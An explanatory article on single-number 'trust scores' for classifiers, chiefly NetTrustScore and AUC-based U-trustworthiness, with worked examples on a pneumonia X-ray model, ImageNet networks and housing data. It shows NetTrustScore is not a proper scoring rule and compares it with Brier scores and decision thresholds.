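# Single trust scores for classifiers: how they are computed and what they can certify

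## What a trust score for a classifier is meant to summarise

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A medical classifier, for example, may sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rules by which they decide, so a hospital that wants to use one has to test how far it can rely on it. Several research groups have proposed expressing the answer as a single number, usually called a "trust score". They compute this number in different ways and disagree about what it should measure.

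The running example is the X-ray classifier, which returns a probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1 for each image. It predicts "pneumonia" if the probability is 0.5 or higher and "no pneumonia" otherwise. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, so a 0.20 probability of pneumonia means a prediction of "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.80. Its developers evaluate it on a test set of images with known diagnoses that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the predicted class is right. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches the observed share of correct predictions. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.80 should be correct.

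The hospital cares less about the test set than about its operating data, the images the model will classify in use, and the two can differ a good deal. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on X-rays from two American hospital systems and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one of the training hospitals and only about 1% of those from the other, so sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the joint test set. Much of the 0.931 could therefore come from telling those hospitals apart, which would not help the model detect pneumonia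 in the Indiana images.

The drop is sometimes smaller. Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, report that a model for separating normal lungs, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia was 96.8% accurate on 847 public images and 93.7% accurate on 320 images from a hospital in Kuwait. But many developers never run this comparison. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (Sruthy and Navamani, 2026), a review of 76 studies, still lists the lack of testing on outside data among the main obstacles to clinical use.

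### Ten predictions

Even on a fixed test set, it is not obvious what a summary number should measure. Here are ten invented predictions from the X-ray model.

| Image | True diagnosis | Probability of pneumonia | Predicted class | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | 0.99 | pneumonia | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | pneumonia | 0.98 | pneumonia | 0.98 | yes |
| 3 | pneumonia | 0.97 | pneumonia | 0.97 | yes |
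| 4 | pneumonia | 0.96 | pneumonia | 0.96 | yes |
| 5 | no pneumonia | 0.94 | pneumonia | 0.94 | no |
| 6 | no pneumonia | 0.92 | pneumonia | 0.92 | no |
| 7 | no pneumonia | 0.90 | pneumonia | 0.90 | no |
| 8 | no pneumonia | 0.30 | no pneumonia | 0.70 | yes |
| 9 | no pneumonia | 0.25 | no pneumonia | 0.75 | yes |
| 10 | no pneumonia | 0.20 | no pneumonia | 0.80 | yes |

The accuracy is 70%, which is mediocre, since labelling every image "no pneumonia" would give 60%. The calibration is also poor, with an average confidence of 0.89 when only 70% of predictions are correct. The classifier is overconfident when it predicts "pneumonia" (mean confidence 0.95, but only four of seven predictions right) and underconfident when it predicts "no pneumonia" (mean confidence 0.75, with all three right). Yet the ranking is perfect. In all 24 possible pairs of an image with pneumonia and an image without,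 the image with pneumonia has the higher probability, so the AUC is 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95 would make all ten diagnoses correct.

The same model is middling, bad or perfect, depending on the measure. A program could also have perfect calibration on these images but worthless ranking. If it returned 0.40 for every image, it would always predict "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.60 and would be right on six images out of ten. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use a real model for ovarian tumours to show how measures can disagree. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then receive advice against advanced surgery.

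A radiologist looking at one image also wants to know whether this particular prediction is right. A per-prediction trust score should show how likely a single prediction is to be correct. Confidence is the obvious candidate, but it performs poorly in the table. When each correct prediction is paired with each wrong one, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in only 12 of the 21 pairs, which is little better than chance. Confidence therefore doesn't pick out the model's mistakes, even though the probabilities rank the patients perfectly.

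Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) observed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that a classifier's more confident predictions are not necessarily more likely to be correct. They proposed replacing confidence with a score that compares an input with nearby labelled examples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that pathology researchers now use scores of this type to decide which model outputs need review, and warns that such a score can be high when an artifact in the image drives the prediction.

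A model-level trust score is one number for the whole classifier rather than for a single prediction. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) drew this distinction in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* and complained that earlier work had dealt mostly with individual predictions. The name "trust score" doesn't reliably show which kind is meant. Jiang and colleagues use it for a score on a single prediction, while Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, compute a "Trust Score" for each input and then average over the dataset. Averaging is a natural way to get from single predictions to a whole model, but a classifier with a high average can still make a few predictions that nobody should act on.

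### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The "trust" in these names is different from trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards something, trustworthiness is a property of the thing, and reliance is an action, such as the doctor following the model's output. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other. A person's reliance on a system may also not match their trust in it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, note that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without checking its advice, and that another may have to rely on a system they hardly trust. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people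 to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine is the right sort of thing to trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier, for whom trust is reliance on another's good will, and on Russell Hardin, for whom it includes a belief that the other party's interests encapsulate one's own. An AI system has no good will towards a patient, so on this view a patient can rely on it but cannot trust it in the full sense. Jacovi and Miller disagree, arguing that people attribute intentions to AI models and so do not treat them like a stool that one expects to hold one's weight, which is Baier's example of mere reliance. That seems true as psychology, but it doesn't show that the attitude is fitting.

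The dispute matters little here. Both sides can agree that a model may be more or less dependable at a given job. A number computed from a model and a test set can measure no more than that, because the calculation includes nothing about users. Jacovi and Miller make the related point that accuracy tests can provide evidence of trustworthiness but do not measure trust, since nobody in the test takes a risk. Strictly speaking, then, a "trust score" is a candidate measure of trustworthiness.

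### Trustworthy to do what?

In ordinary speech, one person trusts another to do something in particular. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, take the form "A trusts B to do X" from the philosophical literature, where A is the user, B the predictive model and X the task. They drop A because they are interested in the model rather than the user's state of mind, and ask whether "B is trustworthy to do X". Jacovi and Miller call X a contract. They define a model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it, and a person as trusting the model if they perceive it as trustworthy to the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. They hold that any discussion of trust in AI must make the contract explicit.

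The ten predictions show why a trust score is incomplete unless it is tied to a specific task. If the task is to order the images so that a radiologist reads the sickest patients first, the model does it perfectly on this small test. If the task is to tell the doctor how probable pneumonia is, the model fails, since it gives a probability of 0.92 for a patient with no pneumonia. If the task is to start treatment whenever the predicted class is pneumonia, the model misses nobody but treats three people needlessly, and whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the treatment is. The hospital could not tell from a single trust score which of these tasks it can hand over. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and good calibration do not establish that a model is fit to aid a medical decision, because neither measure accounts for how harmful each kind of error is.

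The task X also has to include the setting. A model can perform well on samples like its training data and poorly on others, even when the task has the same name. "Detect pneumonia at the two training hospitals" is therefore a different X from "detect pneumonia in Indiana".

Developers cannot foresee every use, so a general score may still be useful for a first comparison. Wong and colleagues recommend their own score partly for picking out candidate models for closer analysis. This modest use is defensible, but it assumes that the score measures a property the eventual task requires. The researcher Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and Miller quote, raises a stronger objection to any general score. He is positive that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones, and he concludes that trust does not fit on a single scale. Jacovi and Miller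 accept this for trust in general but not for trust in one particular contract. If they are right, one number may be a sensible summary of trust in a single contract, but there is no reason to expect it to work for every contract.

Making X explicit also lets us say when trust is well founded. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts the X-ray model because its display looks expensive. The model may be excellent, since well-funded projects tend to have both good displays and good models, but the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Their proposed test is roughly to measure people's trust, make the model worse or better, and then measure their trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

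A trust score could provide the missing causal link between a model's quality and a doctor's trust in it, provided the score changes when the quality does. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines and the model gets worse, but last year's score stays on file, doctors will base their trust on the outdated score.

### What it means to certify a model

Certifying a model means establishing a stated bound on a stated property, for stated data, at a stated level of confidence. "Confidence" here means how often the testing procedure yields a true bound, not how confident the model is in a prediction. If the ten images were an independent random draw from the hospital's operating data, seven correct predictions would certify, at the 95% level, that accuracy on those data is at least 39%, but would certify nothing about accuracy in Indiana.

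Writers on trust scores often use "certify" loosely. Wong and colleagues hope that better metrics will help regulators in "certifying" neural networks, and the subtitle of the paper by Ralinirina and colleagues includes "Trust Certification". Both papers offer scores, and a score becomes a certificate only when someone adds the bound, the data and the level of confidence. Even then, the certificate rests on assumptions. Jacovi and Miller list three for any test: the test data must accurately represent their source, the source must not change appreciably over time, and a good result on the metric must imply that the model can keep the contract. The choice of metric falls under the third assumption, and the proposals differ on it.

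### The rival answers

Wong and colleagues want a trust score to show how well placed the model's confidence is, so their NetTrustScore rises with confidence in right answers and falls with confidence in wrong ones. Vashistha and Farahi want it to reflect the model's value for decisions. They recommend AUC because, for a broad class of tasks, a model that ranks cases correctly allows the best decisions even when its probabilities are wrong. The work of Jiang and colleagues on single predictions suggests judging a model by how well its likely errors can be told from its correct predictions, so that a person can take over the doubtful cases. Ralinirina and colleagues score the explanations that methods such as SHAP and LIME produce for the model's predictions, based on how stable they are and how faithfully they reflect what the model uses. Others would combine several qualities. *Bridging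 Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), for example, assesses a system against a set of interdependent ethical requirements using PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages by their links, and the related TrustRank.

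## Scoring how well a model's confidence is placed

Wong and colleagues start from a thought experiment in which an oracle knows the right answer to every question and can see how confident each actor is in their answer. They assume that the oracle's trust in an actor falls when the actor gives wrong answers with great confidence or right answers hesitantly.

Wong and colleagues find support for this in social psychology. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, participants judged confident or cautious people and then learned how well those people had performed. Participants thought less of the confident people who had performed badly and avoided them as collaborators, but they also rated cautious people below confident ones. Wong and colleagues also say that the measure should be simple enough for an operator to recompute regularly, to notice when changing data have made a model untrustworthy,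 and that a user should be able to understand it.

### From one answer to one number

The first step is a score for a single prediction, which Wong and colleagues call question-answer trust. If the model has confidence C in its answer, then

- Q = C^α if the answer is right,
- Q = (1 − C)^β if the answer is wrong.

The exponents α and β control how steeply the reward and the penalty change with confidence. Wong and colleagues set both to 1 in their experiments, so a right answer scores its confidence and a wrong answer scores 1 minus its confidence. In the X-ray example, image 1 (right, confidence 0.99) scores 0.99, image 8 (right, confidence 0.70) scores 0.70, and image 5 (wrong, confidence 0.94) scores 0.06.

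The trust density for an answer such as "pneumonia" is the distribution of Q over the questions that belong to that answer, drawn as a smooth curve. The trust spectrum shows the mean of Q for each answer. NetTrustScore is the average of these means, weighted by how often each answer occurs. On a test set, this equals the plain average of Q over all predictions.

Of the ten X-rays, the four with pneumonia have a mean Q of 0.975 and the six without it have a mean of 0.415. Weighting these means by 0.4 and 0.6 gives a NetTrustScore of 0.639.

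That calculation groups the images by true diagnosis. Wong and colleagues define the spectrum in terms of the true answer, but they describe the density as covering the questions that the model answers in a given way, which suggests grouping by predicted class. The choice of grouping changes the spectrum but not the overall score. When the images are grouped by predicted class, the mean is 0.59 for "pneumonia" and 0.75 for "no pneumonia", so the lower-scoring class changes. Readers of a trust spectrum therefore need to know which grouping it uses.

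### The test on four image networks

Wong and colleagues tested the score on four networks in common use in 2020, using 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The networks are now dated, but the results still show how the score behaves. The fifth column below can be calculated from the three before it.

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence overall | NetTrustScore |
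|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.724 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.808 | 0.776 |

For ResNet-50, the mean Q is 0.887 for right answers and 1 − 0.565 = 0.435 for wrong answers. Weighting these means by the shares of right and wrong answers gives 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435 ≈ 0.777, which matches the published score of 0.776 up to rounding.

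ResNet-50 is about 11 percentage points more accurate than MobileNet-V1, but its NetTrustScore is only 6.3 points higher. Wong and colleagues conclude that small, efficient networks can be nearly as trustworthy as larger, more accurate ones. The gap is smaller partly because ResNet-50 is more confident than the others when it is wrong. But the scoring method also narrows it, because a wrong answer still scores between 0.43 and 0.51 on average, so each extra error lowers a model's total by much less than a full point. The four networks rank in the same order by NetTrustScore as by accuracy, so in this test the score would not have changed anyone's choice among them.

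### The confidence that scores best

A measure of how well placed a model's confidence is should give its best value to a model that reports its true chance of being right. NetTrustScore does not. Suppose a prediction is right with probability p and the model reports confidence C. With α = β = 1, the expected score is

pC + (1 − p)(1 − C) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)C.

This is linear in C. If p is above 1/2, it increases with C, so the best report is C = 1, even if p is far from 1.

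Suppose two models give identical answers and are right 80% of the time. The first reports a confidence of 0.8 for each answer and scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second always reports 1.0 and scores 0.80. The second model gets the higher score even though it reports full confidence in the 20% of answers it gets wrong, which is the fault described in the thought experiment. The Brier score, an older measure, averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. It is 0.16 for the first model and 0.20 for the second.

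Likewise, if the model kept its predictions for the ten X-rays but reported a confidence of 1.0 for each, its NetTrustScore would rise from 0.639 to 0.70, even though three of those predictions are pneumonia in healthy patients.

When p is below 1/2, the line slopes downwards and the lowest available confidence gives the best score. The formula therefore rewards understating confidence below 1/2 as well as overstating it above. With two classes, p is never below 1/2 if the classifier predicts the more probable class. With many classes it can be, since the most probable class may have a probability of only 0.3. This is why constant certainty would not have helped ResNet-50, whose score would have dropped from 0.776 to its accuracy of 0.756.

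*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), a study of hospital deaths, points out that with two classes and α = β = 1, NetTrustScore is the mean probability that the model gives to the true class. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses this same quantity as its example of a scoring rule that is not proper. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend such rules because they encourage forecasters to be honest.

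### Whether other exponents help

Wong and colleagues allow α and β to be adjusted. For clinical decision support, where a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, they suggest raising β to penalise overconfidence more heavily. Raising β instead increases the overconfident model's advantage. With β = 2, the model that always reports 1.0 still scores 0.80, because its wrong answers already scored 0. The honest model's wrong answers now score 0.04 instead of 0.2, and its total falls from 0.68 to 0.648. More generally, the expected score pC + (1 − p)(1 − C)² is convex in C, so its maximum is at one end of the range, and for every p above 1/2 that end is C = 1.

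Exponents below 1 do better. If α = β = a, with a between 0 and 1, the curve bends the other way and has a peak inside the range. Setting its slope to zero gives

C / (1 − C) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(1 − a)).

The best report therefore has odds equal to the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 the power is 2, so if the true odds are 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8), the best report is 16 to 1, or a confidence of 0.94. The best report approaches the honest one only as a nears 0, because the power then approaches 1. The table gives results for a model that is right 80% of the time.

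| α | β | Score if it reports 0.8 | Score if it reports 1.0 | Best confidence to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.648 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.800 | 0.82 |

Very small exponents create a different problem, because they give models of very different accuracy nearly the same score. At a = 0.1, an honest model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.953, and one that is right half the time scores 0.933. At a = 0, every answer except a total error scores 1.

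No positive exponents α and β make honest reporting (C = p) maximize the expected score for every p. For p strictly between 0 and 1, honesty can be optimal only if the slope of the expected score is zero at C = p, where it equals αp^α − β(1 − p)^β. Since αp^α rises with p and β(1 − p)^β falls, the slope is zero for at most one value of p.

Someone can accept everything that Wong and colleagues assume about trust in their thought experiment and still reject NetTrustScore, because the fault is in the formula. Consider a score of 1 − (1 − C)² for a right answer and 1 − C² for a wrong one, which is one minus the Brier score. It also falls when an actor is confidently wrong or hesitantly right, so it satisfies both of their assumptions. But it ranks the honest 80% model above the always-certain one, at 0.84 to 0.80.

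This matters mainly when someone uses NetTrustScore to choose between models or to decide whether a change has improved one. Developers usually train networks on the logarithmic score, which is proper, so a network that nobody has tuned for NetTrustScore is not rewarded for exaggerating its confidence.

### A test on simulated data

Vashistha and Farahi tested NetTrustScore on simulated data, for which they knew the true probability of every outcome. They generated 400 datasets of 15,000 cases. Each case had three normally distributed features, and the log-odds of class 1, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, were 0.5X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃. The first classifier was optimal because it reported the true probabilities. The second added 1 to the log-odds of every case, so that a case with a true probability of 0.50 received 0.73. This made its probabilities miscalibrated but kept the cases in the same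 order. A third classifier ignored X₃. Vashistha and Farahi report that NetTrustScore ranked the second classifier above the optimal one, and warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the optimal classifier was inferior.

Vashistha and Farahi may not have computed the score as Wong and colleagues define it. In a separate test on company bankruptcies, they give a NetTrustScore of 0.051 for a model that is 96.9% accurate. This is impossible with two classes, because the predicted class always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the right answers alone would bring the average to at least 0.48. Such a low score would make sense if they took C to be the probability of class 1 even when the model predicted class 0.

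That substitution would also explain the simulation. If the three features have mean 0 and variance 1, it gives the optimal classifier about 0.50 and the shifted one about 0.55, which matches the order Vashistha and Farahi report. Wong and colleagues' own formula reverses the order, giving about 0.61 for the optimal classifier and 0.60 for the shifted one. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against NetTrustScore as published. The objection behind it still holds on the same data, because a classifier that gave the same answers as the optimal one but always reported a confidence of 1.0 would score about 0.70.

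### What the spectrum and the density add

Wong and colleagues could reply that they never recommended the use criticized here. They call their metrics "by no means perfect" and expect the analyst to examine promising models through the spectrum and the densities. In their results, ResNet-50 has the highest NetTrustScore of the four networks, but the spectrum shows that all four do badly on "screen" and "monitor". The density for "screen" shows that ResNet-50's scores fall into two clusters, one of them very low. Wong and colleagues suggest looking for what the images in the low cluster have in common, which could lead a developer to a fault in the network or dataset.

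All four networks have fairly high means for "teapot", but the means differ enough to give a developer who cares about teapots a reason to prefer one of them. For the answer "hammer", MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 have almost the same mean in the spectrum, but the density shows that MobileNet-V2's scores gather near 0 and 1, while many of ShuffleNet-V2's lie in the middle. A user who wants to know how bad the worst answers are would learn little from the mean.

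This is a good reply to the complaint that one number hides detail, but only a partial reply to the complaint about exaggeration, because the spectrum averages the same Q. If a model always reports 1.0, its spectrum is just its accuracy on each class. For a two-class model, that will usually look better than the spectrum of a model that gives the same answers but reports its confidence accurately. The density is more informative, since constant certainty would appear as a spike at 0 beside the spike at 1. But the reader has to know that the spike at 0 is a warning, because the summary score will have gone up.

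*Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) further splits each density into one curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. For "monitor", the paper finds that ResNet-50 is too cautious when right and too confident when wrong. The two curves overlap so much that Q alone does little to separate its mistakes from its correct answers. These curves are enough to check calibration. A right answer with confidence 0.8 has Q = 0.8 and a wrong one has Q = 0.2, so comparing the first curve at 0.8 with the second at 0.2 gives the share of answers at that confidence that are right. A reader with both curves could therefore detect the exaggeration that NetTrustScore favours, but this would be an ordinary calibration check.

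### The trust matrix

The same paper introduces the trust matrix, a grid with a cell for each pairing of a true answer with a model's answer. Each cell contains the mean Q for the images in it. Right answers lie on the diagonal and mistakes lie off it. For the ten X-rays the grid is small:

| True diagnosis | Model answers "pneumonia" | Model answers "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.975 | no cases |
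| no pneumonia | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The 0.08 means that the model is very confident when it mistakes a healthy patient for a sick one. Neither version of the spectrum shows this, because both average these mistakes with correct answers.

Hryniowski and colleagues drew the matrix for ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 on the same 2,500 photographs. ResNet-50 was overconfident when it confused street signs with switches, as was MobileNet-V2 when it confused table lamps with cellphones. They propose collecting more training images for such pairs. MobileNet-V2 also confused rocking chairs with acoustic guitars, but with low confidence, and for mistakes like this they suggest adding a second classifier to decide the uncertain cases. MobileNet-V2 has the lower NetTrustScore, but its wrong answers score higher on average, at 0.507 against ResNet-50's 0.435. Hryniowski and colleagues consider this an advantage,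 because a person or another system can catch low-confidence mistakes more easily.

The matrix is a limited guide to what needs fixing because each cell gives the mean score for a type of mistake, not how often it occurs. One confident mistake therefore looks as bad as a hundred equally confident ones. ResNet-50 made about 610 mistakes in the whole test, spread over all the off-diagonal cells, so some of the darkest cells may contain very few images. An analyst would want the counts alongside the matrix.

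### Later uses

In *Insights into Fairness through Trust* (Wong, Hryniowski and Wang, 2020), the same three researchers applied the score to a network that predicts whether credit card holders in Taiwan will default. The network was 70.9% accurate and had a NetTrustScore of 0.618. They report that its mean confidence was 0.734 when it was right and 0.665 when it was wrong, which makes 0.714 overall, almost the same as its accuracy. This match does not prove good calibration at every level of confidence, but it gives no sign of general overconfidence. The researchers nevertheless call the network "quite overconfident" and treat the gap between its accuracy and its NetTrustScore as a shortfall in trustworthiness. With two classes, a well-calibrated model that sometimes reports confidence below 1.0 will always have a NetTrustScore below its accuracy, and this network could have closed the gap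 by reporting 1.0 every time.

They also compared groups of customers. The score was similar for men and women, 2% lower for people with a high school education than for those with a graduate education, and 3.6% lower for people aged 50 and over than for people in their twenties. They take the lower scores as a possible sign of bias, which is worth investigating, but the scores could also differ without bias. If a model's confidence in a prediction equals its probability p of being right, its score averages p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is one half. A group whose defaults are harder to predict will therefore score lower even if the model's confidence is perfectly placed for everyone in it.

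*Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) moved from measuring a model to improving it. It made NetTrustScore the reward its system is designed to increase, because the score is simple, quick to compute and easy to interpret. The system looks for suspicious predictions, asks a person to label them, and retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. On deliberately corrupted images of digits and clothing, both accuracy and NetTrustScore rose after a few extra labels. The rise in accuracy shows that the model improved, so exaggerated confidence can't fully explain the higher score. But the system checks only predictions with a confidence between 0.65 and 0.95 and accepts anything above 0.95 as trustworthy. A retrained model that became more confident without becoming more accurate could therefore receive a higher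 score and have fewer of its predictions checked.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues also changed the weights so that every class counts equally in the average, however common it is. On the ten X-rays this would raise the score from 0.639 to 0.695, because the model does well on the smaller class. The "NetTrustScore" in two papers may therefore not be the same quantity.

Class sizes matter in the hospital mortality study too. The study removed patient data in stages, retrained its models each time, and measured how the score fell. When data was removed at random, the score still averaged between 0.89 and 0.92 over the whole process, which ended with no patient data at all. Most patients survive, so a model that has no information about a patient can assign a high probability to survival and usually be right. A NetTrustScore of 0.9 on such a task may therefore be little evidence of what the model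 has learned.

Some later authors no longer advise looking beyond the single number. *Towards Building a Trustworthy Deep Learning Framework for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) says that a higher score means a more trustworthy model. TrustPy, a Python package available since 2025, computes the score, and its makers present it as a check on a model before deployment. It also plots the spectrum and calculates separate results for right and wrong answers. It seems to have few users so far, with 84 downloads in a month according to its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *trustpy-tools*.

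Ainam, Rahul and colleagues (2025) set a pass mark in *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze*. Their classifier watches video of trainees inserting a breathing tube into a manikin and judges whether the attempt succeeded. They compared a version that uses only the video with one that also uses a record of where the trainee looked. Adding the gaze data raised the trust score for successful attempts from 0.741 to 0.906 and barely changed the score for unsuccessful ones, which went from 0.943 to 0.935. Accuracy also rose, from 89.8% to 93.2%, so the version with gaze data is probably better.

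The pass mark of 0.8 is harder to defend. Ainam and colleagues hold that clinicians will accept the model only if it is trustworthy, and that it must score above 0.8 to show this. They do not explain why 0.8 is the right level, and the accuracy needed to reach it depends on how the model reports its confidence. A two-class model that is equally confident in all its answers, with confidence that matches its accuracy, must be right about 89% of the time, while a model that always reports 100% confidence needs to be right only 80% of the time.

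## Scoring a model by its value for decisions

A hospital might buy a classifier to help decide whom to treat. Two groups of researchers agree that a trustworthy model leads to good decisions, but they score it differently. One group wants accurate probabilities and measures them with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, while the other wants only for the model to rank cases correctly, which it measures with AUC.

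Both approaches depend on what errors cost. Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs c, failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a patient has pneumonia with probability p, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and no treatment has an expected cost of p(1 − c). Treatment has the lower expected cost when p is above c, so the best threshold is c. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is right only when both errors are equally costly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that missing a cyberattack is ten times as costly as investigating a false alarm. An analyst should then investigate any alert with a probability of attack above 1/11, or about 0.09.

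### Honest probabilities

For a two-class model, the Brier score is the average of (s − y)², where s is the stated probability of pneumonia and y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. It is proper because, if the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when s = p. The second does not depend on s at all.

The score for a whole test set splits the same way. If we group the cases by stated probability and let p be the share of positive cases in each group, the average of the first term is the calibration loss and the average of the second is the refinement loss. The refinement loss is small when each group is almost entirely sick or almost entirely healthy. Replacing each stated probability with the observed share in its group removes the calibration loss and does not change the refinement loss.

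The X-ray model has a Brier score of 0.274 on the ten images. The program that returns 0.40 for every image has a better score, 0.240. The model's loss comes entirely from calibration, since its ranking is perfect, and the program's comes entirely from refinement. If the two errors are equally harmful and the hospital uses the probabilities without adjusting them, the model makes three errors and the program makes four. If false alarms are four times as harmful as misses, the threshold for treatment is 0.8. The model's three false alarms then do as much harm as 12 misses, while a hospital using the program treats nobody and misses four patients.

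If the costs are doubled, so that a false alarm costs 2c and a miss 2(1 − c), the Brier score is the average loss when every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Image 5, for example, shows a healthy patient with a stated probability of 0.94. A doctor who follows the model treats this patient whenever c is below 0.94, at a cost of 2c. The area under 2c from 0 to 0.94 is 0.94², or 0.8836, which is the squared error for that image. For a sick patient with a stated probability of s, the doctor fails to treat whenever c is above s, and the area under 2(1 − c) from s to 1 is (1 − s)², again the squared error. The Brier score is also the area under the Brier curve, a plot of the loss at each c described in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025).

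This gives the squared error a practical meaning, but few hospitals consider all values of c equally likely.

### Correct ranking

Vashistha and Farahi score a model by its maximum expected utility, which is its expected utility when the user picks the best threshold for it. They do not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A model is U-trustworthy for a class of utility functions if no other model has a higher maximum expected utility for any function in the class. The definition covers tasks in which the best policy is to act on every case that scores above some threshold, including all tasks with fixed rewards for correct decisions and fixed penalties for errors.

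Their main theorem is that a properly ranked model, one that puts cases in the same order as their true probabilities, is U-trustworthy. Suppose the ideal policy is to treat the 30 patients with the highest true probabilities. A properly ranked model has the same 30 patients at the top of its list, so some threshold selects exactly those patients, whatever probabilities the model assigns them. Their second theorem is that a model is properly ranked if and only if its AUC equals that of the true probabilities, which is the highest attainable. They therefore recommend AUC as the measure of trustworthiness.

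Their simulation supports the first theorem. The classifier that overstated every case's log-odds by 1 had about the same maximum utility as the optimal one. The classifier that ignored one of the three features was almost perfectly calibrated, but its maximum utility was lower because it had less information. Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for U-trustworthiness.

But the hospital still has to find the threshold, which is c if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If the model only ranks cases well, the hospital needs labelled cases to search for the threshold, and must search again whenever the costs change. If the costs depend on the patient's age, each age group may need its own search. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated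 model amounts to recalibrating it, so the ranking approach leaves calibration to the user.

The theorems also describe only the best possible model. They do not imply that, of two imperfect models, the one with the higher AUC leads to better decisions. A hospital cannot tell whether a model with an AUC of 0.85 has reached the maximum either, because the maximum is unknown in practice, as Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge.

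### The housing data

Their evidence for using AUC to compare imperfect models comes mainly from the 2019 American Housing Survey. They trained models to predict which of 48,660 households owned their homes, using a random forest (which combines many decision trees), logistic regression, and nearest neighbours (which classifies a household by the most similar ones in the training data). The best value in each row is in bold.

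| Measure | Random forest | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | **0.797** ± 0.003 | 0.788 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.003 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 ± 0.005 | **0.736** ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.004 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.182 ± 0.001 | **0.177** ± 0.002 | 0.180 ± 0.002 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.580 ± 0.001 | 0.591 ± 0.002 | **0.598** ± 0.002 |
| Maximum utility | **0.744** ± 0.004 | 0.739 ± 0.004 | 0.735 ± 0.004 |

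The forest has the highest AUC and utility, while logistic regression has the best accuracy and Brier score, and nearest neighbours has the best NetTrustScore. Vashistha and Farahi conclude that AUC is the reliable guide, but the utilities differ by only 0.005 and 0.004 from one model to the next, about one standard error.

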